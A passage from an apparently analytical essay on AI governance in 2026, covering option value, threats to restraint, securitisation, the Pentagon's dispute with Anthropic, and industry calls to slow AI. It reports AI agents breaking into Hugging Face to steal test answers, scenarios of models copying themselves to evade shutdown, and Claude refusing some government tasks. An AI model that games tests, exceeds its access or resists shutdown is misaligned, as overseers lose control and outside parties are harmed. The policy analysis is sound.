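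Missing evidence also makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on restraint, because AI developers and governments don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) draws a parallel with experiments on climate change in which groups could avoid a catastrophe only if the players contributed enough. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.

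### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In economics, "option value" is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies adopting AI and explains that the ability to wait is an asset when a commitment is hard to undo. Opponents of early regulation can use this argument, since a bad rule may be hard to repeal.

But the argument can also favour acting early. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises a 1974 version by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that keeping the ability to act differently later has value. A government can leave a valley alone and still dam it in ten years, but it can't easily restore the valley after flooding it. The choice depends on which mistake is easier to correct. Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone had to obey it, whereas no government can recall a model that people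 have downloaded.

A cheap measure can be worthwhile even when strict rules are not, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government will learn in three years whether advanced AI is dangerous. If it is, letting development continue would cost $1,000 billion, while restraining it would cost $200 billion. If the government does nothing in the meantime, it has a 50% chance of still being able to restrain AI. If it spends $2 billion now on tracking chips and training inspectors, the chance rises to 80%. It could also restrain AI immediately, which would cost $200 billion whether or not the danger was real.

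| Policy | Expected cost if the chance of danger is 10% | Expected cost if the chance of danger is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain AI now | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Wait without preparing | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Spend $2 billion now, then decide | $38 billion | $5.6 billion |

If the danger is real and the government hasn't prepared, it has an even chance of paying $200 billion or losing $1,000 billion, an average of $600 billion. If the chance of danger is 10%, the expected cost is $60 billion, and the cheap measure saves a net $22 billion. At 1% the measure saves a net $0.4 billion and is still the best policy, but below about 0.8% it costs more than it saves. An official who puts the danger at 10% and one who puts it at 1% could therefore agree on the measure, although neither should want to restrain AI at once.

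However, the measure must raise the chance of later restraint enough to justify its cost. If it raised that chance from 50% to only 52%, it would save $1.6 billion at the higher probability and cost $2 billion. The government must also learn about the danger in time. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) involves the same trade-off. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near. The case for acting early looks stronger for AI, because its capabilities are changing faster than anyone can measure their dangers.

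*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a similar legal position. It applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which governments may act against a possible catastrophe without conclusive evidence but should choose the least costly means.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett asks what could take away the option of restraint. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His paper starts with a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips. They would also restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade, and check each other's compliance.

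Barnett then describes 15 developments that could make this plan much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to control hardware | Developers or states evade chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | – |
| Erosion of the training limit | – | Developers train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need less training |
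| Dangerous models | – | – | Somebody develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run by itself |
| Loss of political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | – |

Governments can monitor only the chips they can find. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely.

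Even perfect tracking would fail if a small cluster could train a dangerous model. By the estimates Barnett cites, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three to 60 each year, and these gains can't be reversed once researchers know the methods. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 400 after five years at the slowest rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the fastest.

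Creating a dangerous model is just as hard to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted its model couldn't prove to a rival state that no copy remained, so governments would have to monitor even small clusters. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and evade attempts to shut it down, governments might have to consider measures as extreme as switching off the global internet, which still might not work.

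Barnett is more hopeful about politics and rates both company influence and the refusal of verification as reversible. A new Congress can stop listening to lobbyists. Governments can change their minds about inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties. But Barnett also finds that refusing verification can lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, so a political obstacle that lasts only a few years could do permanent damage.

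Nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance, so Barnett recommends taking relatively cheap measures early that would not stop AI development. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how data centres use their chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and exchange information with rivals.

The ratings are based on judgement, not measurement. The paper also defines a dangerous model very broadly, to include any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. AI companies already use their models for research, so by that definition the window before dangerous models exist may have partly closed.

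Some of the measures also have drawbacks besides their cost. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large companies. That would make chips easier to track but would give those companies even more power. It also conflicts with Collingridge's advice. Genus and Stirling explain that he preferred systems made of many small units, because a society can change them more easily than a few huge and expensive ones.

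### When early rules aim at the wrong danger

A government that acts before it has good evidence may prepare for the wrong thing. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic at the top of its register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but its pandemic plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a disease, as they did with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and a similar one from the United States. In the mid-2000s, 12 of the 15 American scenarios for national emergency planning concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities that officials derived from them neglected other threats.

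AI laws could make the same mistake. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act identify the most dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. But developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing. Parson gives an older example of legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research so clumsily that scientists easily worked around the bans.

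This is a good reason to avoid detailed early rules about one kind of harm, but a weaker objection to measures that help against many. Incident reports, outside testers and the power to halt a model are useful whether the threat turns out to be a pathogen or an escaped agent. Governments can also write rules that change with the evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that, when regulators are still learning about a technology's dangers, a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best protection in the worst case, however the learning happens. Parson also favours rules that regulators can tighten or loosen, but acknowledges that such rules move some power from elected legislators to experts.

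### Whether better response can make up for weak prevention

Since prevention will sometimes fail, some researchers want governments to put more effort into response. Mengesha points out that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every danger. If each of 100 independent attempts to misuse a model had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. Yet the safety policies of AI companies mostly cover tests and release decisions, and include little about what laboratories, cloud providers and governments would do together once something had gone wrong.

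Mengesha proposes a registry in which organisations such as AI laboratories and cloud providers each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority could then find gaps, such as a laboratory relying on a cloud provider to cut off an escaped model when the provider has no plan for doing so. Companies might still file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out.

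Mengesha sees response as a complement to prevention, and prevention as the better investment against threats to human survival. Politicians might still treat response as a substitute, because voters reward relief and a published plan looks like action. But preparing to respond is politically difficult for much the same reason as prevention, since somebody has to pay for it before anything has happened.

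Governments also seem least prepared for the most unfamiliar crises. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues wrote scenarios covering biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each scenario, they judged which capabilities a competent government would need, whether it could improvise them in time, and whether anything could replace them. All but one of the 13 capabilities they rated generally needed to be prepared in advance. Existing institutions could handle parts of the biological and cyber crises, but were much less able to cope with the other two.

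Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all ready. The ratings cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities listed, with at most two ratings for each, and the numbers are meant to be illustrative. The overall pattern is still plausible, because health and cybersecurity agencies have dealt with many emergencies, while no agency has much practice at recapturing an AI system. China includes AI in its national emergency planning, but Britain's risk register still lists it as a slow-moving problem rather than a possible emergency.

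Responding to a harm after it appears works best when officials can stop it faster than it spreads and repair the damage. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). A security researcher soon found a way to halt it, and hospitals got their systems back. The same approach can contain many AI harms, including most fraud and an agent that misbehaves on its developer's own servers.

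Doctors and health agencies can limit a biological attack with isolation and vaccines, but they can't save the people who die before anyone notices it. The study of crisis capabilities rated biological crises as easier to manage because it assessed whether officials could act, not how many people would die first. Very little can be done once a model's weights have been published, a model keeps copying itself to hidden servers, or a ruler has used AI to become impossible to remove, so governments have the strongest reason to spend money and political effort on preventing these harms.

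### Disasters that open the way for law

A visible disaster can push governments to act when years of warnings have not. Wilkinson and colleagues call rare shocks "focusing events" when they hold public attention and weaken the groups that normally block change. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries on both sides of the Cold War agreed on binding conventions on nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and stricter international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues think an AI disaster could end the deadlock between the United States and China, though they don't wish for one.

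Opportunities to pass laws after a disaster don't last long, so governments mostly use the institutions and drafts they already have. American drug law is an example. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Under that law Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. After the public learned of this in 1962, Congress passed a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver. It used that bill because it was ready, although the best-known provision, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked, had little to do with birth defects.

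An AI disaster might not bring rivals together as the financial crisis did. That crisis hurt all the major economies at once, and experts understood how it spread. If an AI system crippled hospitals only in the United States and nobody could prove where it came from, many Americans might suspect China, and the disaster could speed up the AI race between the two countries.

Laws written in haste can also outlast the emergency that prompted them. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress didn't end the practice until 2015. After an AI disaster, a frightened legislature might regulate only the kind of accident that had just happened, or give an agency sweeping powers over computing with no expiry date.

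Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties now, including agreed limits on what AI may do, and to give their AI safety institutes legal powers to use in a crisis. Congress could already take up three draft laws on frontier AI. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for binding rules without killing anyone, which suggests that a disaster need not be large to change politics. But governments cannot count on the first real disaster being small. If it is a new pathogen or a model that copies itself across the internet, laws passed in response will come too late to stop it.

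## What changes when AI is treated as a matter of national security

A government can act quickly before a disaster happens if its leaders convince others that a technology already threatens the country's survival. They can then use powers normally reserved for wars and emergencies. These powers can help prevent harm from AI, because ordinary legislation is slow, but they can also remove the checks that show whether an official has acted for a good reason.

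### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation. It starts when someone with authority, usually a political leader or security official, declares that something threatens the survival of the state or of something else people value. An audience then has to accept the claim. Depending on the decision, the audience may be voters, legislators, judges or civil servants. If the audience accepts it, officials can set aside rules that would otherwise bind them, for example by keeping their evidence secret or acting before the people affected have had a hearing. If the audience refuses, the officials have only attempted securitisation, and the ordinary rules still apply.

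Saying that AI matters for national security falls far short of securitisation. When Senator Cruz argued that state AI laws would help China, he was using a security argument in ordinary politics. Senators debated the proposed ban on those laws and voted to reject it. It would have been securitisation if the president had suspended the laws by emergency decree and Congress and the courts had allowed it.

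*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) explains that, in this theory, security is a status people give to an issue, not an objective condition. The danger may still be real. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that security agencies have an unusual advantage in getting their claims about threats accepted, because they can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme. The audience may therefore have to judge a threat without seeing the evidence for it.

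Critics think this process makes harm from AI harder to prevent. Abiri argues that security framing turns a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has encouraged AI developers to accept lower safety standards for military AI than engineers have long applied to nuclear and other defence systems. On this view, governments become less secure because they rushed unreliable systems into use.

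Others see security as the best available reason for strict rules. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" group as civil nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Developers would have to prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model. After deployment, they would have to report incidents to a government agency, which would help decide how they should change their procedures. Ortega wants a statute to require all this, so the proposal appeals to the urgency of security without bypassing the legislature.

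### Military systems and the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. The Act therefore doesn't require the maker of a system that picks targets for an army to manage its risks, document how it works or let humans oversee it. It does require this of the maker of a high-risk medical system, even though the targeting system's mistakes could kill more people.

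The EU exemption is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. The EU's treaties already left national security to the member states, so lawmakers didn't need to invoke a new threat from AI to justify it. They also argued that international law was better suited to regulating lethal force. Armies also have their own rules. For example, a Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 required that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

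The EU AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses doesn't cover every system that armed forces use. A system with both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, and a company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market still has to meet the Act's duties for such models. The bigger weakness is that the Act covers policing but doesn't define national security, so a government could try to exempt a surveillance tool by describing it as a security system. Outsiders would find that claim hard to challenge if the details were secret.

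When legislators don't regulate military uses of AI, the supplier's contract may be one of the few ways for anyone outside the armed forces to limit them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, decided to stop accepting such limits in its contracts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted these two limits for some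 time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Amodei gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons that fight without human control and on surveillance. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

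Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the country and the second treats it as essential.

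Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. Agencies began to comply that day, before anyone had shown them a risk assessment. Emil Michael, an under secretary, completed a four-page assessment on 2 March. In it he warned of hidden "backdoors", but also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice.

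### How two courts reached different answers

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Both suits began on 9 March.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
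| Whether motive matters | Yes, because the law concerns hostile acts | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Lin set aside the designation and blocked Trump's wider ban | The judges left the designation in place |

The judges in Washington deferred to the Pentagon from the start. In April they declined to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September they also accepted that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections. In the terms of securitisation theory, the Washington judges were the only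 one of the two audiences to accept the threat.

For safety, the most important part of the ruling is that it disregards a developer's good intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had told the court that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. By this reasoning, teaching a model to refuse certain tasks, one of the most common safety measures, can count as a supply chain risk if the government wants those tasks done. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

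The Pentagon has a serious argument. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took up Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology that operations depend on. Many people who share Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons would still want elected officials to decide when a country may use them.

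But that argument only justifies changing suppliers, and the Pentagon went much further. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or alter a version already in use, and the military tested each new version before approving it. The refusals Lin examined happened at a public health agency that used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another company. If Hegseth had only wanted a model without limits, he could have accepted that offer and bought one elsewhere.

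The contract limits probably prevented little, since Anthropic couldn't detect violations. The penalty may matter more, because other developers have seen what refusing the Pentagon can cost. Defense News reports that Anthropic estimates its losses from the designation at billions of dollars. That supports the critics' claim about pressure to deploy, at least for military uses. But the dispute didn't concern tests before public release, and in April 2026 agencies were already discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

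Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the military may not return to using Claude. The Pentagon had already completed about two thirds of its move to other systems by June 2026, according to MeriTalk.

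### How Washington withdrew two models

In June 2026, the Trump administration used security powers to hold back frontier models, which critics of securitisation have a harder time explaining. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that developers need the government's permission in practice although no law requires it.

The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview prompted Trump to sign an executive order on 2 June. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute to support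 it, and the order cited none. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the framework was a sound basis for regulation but regretted that it was optional.

Ten days later the Commerce Department relied on a statute to apply export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a public service that can't check every user's nationality would struggle to comply. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, 19 days after the controls began.

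On 26 June, without receiving an order of its own, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told users this was "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described these events as the compulsory approval system its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. The foundation leans right and Conner works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, so this reading doesn't depend on party loyalty.

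The episode shows how quickly the government can act when it uses security powers. The Commerce Department removed the two models from the market ten days after the order, while Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. Security powers also let officials stop a model that its developer had already decided to release, which none of the state laws on frontier AI allows.

### What the action prevented, and who could check

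The withdrawal kept Fable 5, a powerful hacking tool, from the public for 19 days. Software makers could have used that time to fix flaws before attackers found them, as the makers of Firefox had done earlier in the year with Mythos Preview. But the ban on foreign users also shut out hospitals, banks and software companies in allied countries, which might have used Fable 5 to defend themselves. Nobody has published evidence that the ban prevented an attack.

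Commerce might still have been right, but that is hard to judge because it applied no known standard. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gave the share of dangerous requests that each version refused, so readers can see what was wrong with the early version and what OpenAI changed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, finds no formal public rules for deciding which models may go on sale or who gets early access. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner still could not tell which models it covered.

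Secret standards also prevent less harm than published ones. If developers know that a model must refuse certain requests, they can train it to refuse them and test it before asking for approval. If they have to guess, they may fix the wrong thing or try to stay on good terms with officials instead.

The usual ways of checking an official decision were also mostly unavailable. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to ask judges to review an agency's actions, although a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

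Anthropic's history with the administration makes the lack of a standard especially damaging. The government had been fighting Anthropic in court for three months when it restricted the company's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action arbitrary but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Center for American Progress concedes that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It also warns that a president could secretly give one party's election staff early access to a new model and deny it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would currently have no reliable way to find out.

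RANE, a risk consultancy, warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. The 19 days that Fable 5 was off the market equal about a fifth of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December, though Anthropic's researchers could keep working during that time. Commerce could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic had kept its weights private, but export controls can do much less about Chinese open-weight models. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that once the weights are public, controls have to work at some point in the supply chain other than the developer.

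### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and have since removed "safety" from the institutes' names. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI.

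The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since changed its name again to include "super intelligence". CAISI's new tasks included assessing the AI of foreign adversaries and defending American companies against what the government considers unnecessary foreign regulation. At the time of the first name change, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later, his department took two models off the market on national security grounds.

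Much of the technical work survived. Both institutes still test whether models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they still cooperate, as in their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The British institute also launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research in July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, so the change didn't end its interest in AI that escapes human control. It mainly gave up research on harms to fairness and public debate, which don't look like attacks on the state.

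The change in America affected the purpose of the tests more than their methods. CAISI's estimates of how many months a Chinese model lags behind can inform decisions about both danger and competition. That may make the tests easier to fund, but it also gives foreign governments a reason to doubt CAISI's warnings about their companies' models.

### Which kinds of prevention gain and lose

Treating AI as a matter of national security helps most against dangers that resemble an attack. Governments already employ people who study pathogens, hacking and the theft of secrets, and who have clearance to see details that would be reckless to publish, such as how to defeat a model's biological safeguards. Testing before release, protection of model weights and emergency powers to halt a release therefore fit easily into the work of security agencies. Loss of control fits less well because there may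 be no enemy. However, OpenAI's escaped agents did break into another company's computers, and security agencies know how to handle break-ins.

Limits on the government's own use of AI are likely to weaken, because the officials who decide what threatens the country are often the ones who want the new capability. Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should take part in military decisions doesn't solve this, since no outsider can check whether they follow it. Pacing AI development would also be harder, because rivals would find a classified project much harder to observe than a commercial one. Officials who see AI as a fight for survival will also dislike any measure that gives up part of their country's lead, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts when enmity is high.

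The government can act quickly with less secrecy than the administration has used. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress. An order could still take effect within days. Officials would then have to give a judge their reasons, in private where the details were dangerous, and other developers would learn what they had to fix before their next release.

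## How foreign rivalry and domestic politics combined in the 2026 dispute over slowing AI

The US government can stop a single release with export controls, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but slowing a whole industry takes much wider agreement. Between July and December 2026, employees and heads of rival AI companies asked the government to help them slow down together. The result was a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls that did not limit how fast they could develop AI. Fear of China and domestic politics both shaped this outcome, and each made the other harder to overcome.

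### Bargaining abroad and at home at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international talks as a two-level game. A leader has to satisfy both the foreign government and the people at home who can block a deal, such as legislators, party supporters and industries. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would accept a country's "win-set". Two countries can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

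Suppose the United States offers to drop some of its chip controls if China joins it in limiting the training of stronger models. China's leaders can win over their own officials and companies only if Washington drops at least 30% of the controls. Congress would accept dropping up to 40%, so any figure between 30% and 40% would work. If a campaign about losing to China then lowers Congress's limit to 20%, no deal is possible, even though neither president has changed position.

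A small win-set, the range of deals that would win approval at home, can also help a negotiator. If Congress would tolerate a 60% cut, China could hold out for 55%. If Congress would tolerate only 40%, an American president could truthfully say that it would reject anything higher. Leaders therefore have some reason to encourage hawks at home before talks begin, though doing so risks leaving them with no deal.

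Foreign pressure can also help a policy's supporters. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Some officials in each country already wanted these measures but had been losing the argument at home until other governments asked for them. By the same logic, a Chinese offer to test models as strictly as American companies do would help the members of Congress who want mandatory tests.

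### How fear of a rival affects politics at home

Mark Taylor's *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) explains why foreign threats make governments spend on technology. New technology has opponents at home, such as workers whose skills it replaces and taxpayers who want the money spent on something else. When a foreign threat seems more serious than these domestic disputes, the opponents set them aside and support the spending. Taylor calls this condition "creative insecurity". The United States experienced something like it after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education.

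Bharath Reddy's *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026) starts from a finding by the Takshashila Institution, the Indian think tank where Reddy works, that every major power chose innovation over safety. Reddy uses three loops to explain why that choice is so hard to reverse. In each loop, a chain of causes leads back to where it began.

| Loop | How it runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
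| Build Race | Insecurity leads to industrial policy, which attracts investment and produces more capable AI. The rival does the same, and both feel less secure. | Reinforces itself |
| Sinking Floor | Insecure states refuse binding commitments. International agreements get weaker, nobody trusts them, and states stay insecure. | Reinforces itself |
| Lagging Brake | Harm becomes visible, the public demands oversight, and governments regulate. | Pushes back, but late |

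In Reddy's account, foreign rivalry strengthens the domestic opponents of prevention mainly through money. Fear of a rival brings investment, and lobbying against rules grows with it. Rivalry also improves the opponents' argument. If a company warns that a safety test will help China, rather than objecting to the test's cost, it seems to be defending the country instead of its profits. Opponents can also always point out that a domestic law won't bind the rival.

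Domestic politics in turn makes rivalry between states harder to calm. Politicians who promise voters that they will beat China narrow the range of deals that could win approval at home, and Chinese officials hear the promise too. Elections also make American commitments less reliable. Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office, and a later president could abandon a deal with China just as quickly. Even a call to slow down can add to Chinese suspicion when it comes with a demand for tighter chip controls, as Amodei's did.

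Reddy's loops show the direction of each effect but not its size. If $100 billion of American spending prompted $50 billion of Chinese spending, which prompted another $25 billion of American spending, and so on, the total would level off at $200 billion, but if each round were bigger than the last, spending would grow without limit. Reddy's example of the two most capable states walking away at the Paris summit of February 2025 is also weaker than it looks, because China signed the declaration there. The countries that refused to sign were the United States and Britain.

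The theory of creative insecurity fits 2025 better than 2026. Americans kept quarrelling over data centres despite the threat from China, and in November 2026 voters sided against the centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the issue. The theory also explains why governments spend on a technology but not why they would neglect its safety, since a frightened government could spend the money on safety tests.

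### What the companies asked for

Reddy expects the brake to work sooner when a shocking event makes the danger obvious. OpenAI had disclosed such an event on 21 July, when it reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

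A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by Mowshowitz, reproduces much of the text, in which the employees say that society may need "the option to buy time" and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to act alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them,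 told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities now. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay gives no calculation for this forecast, so the forecast is best read as the opinion of someone who sees unreleased models.

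Amodei also argues in the essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, provided that companies spend it on alignment, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks critics of slowing down were right in 2023 to object that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

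Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
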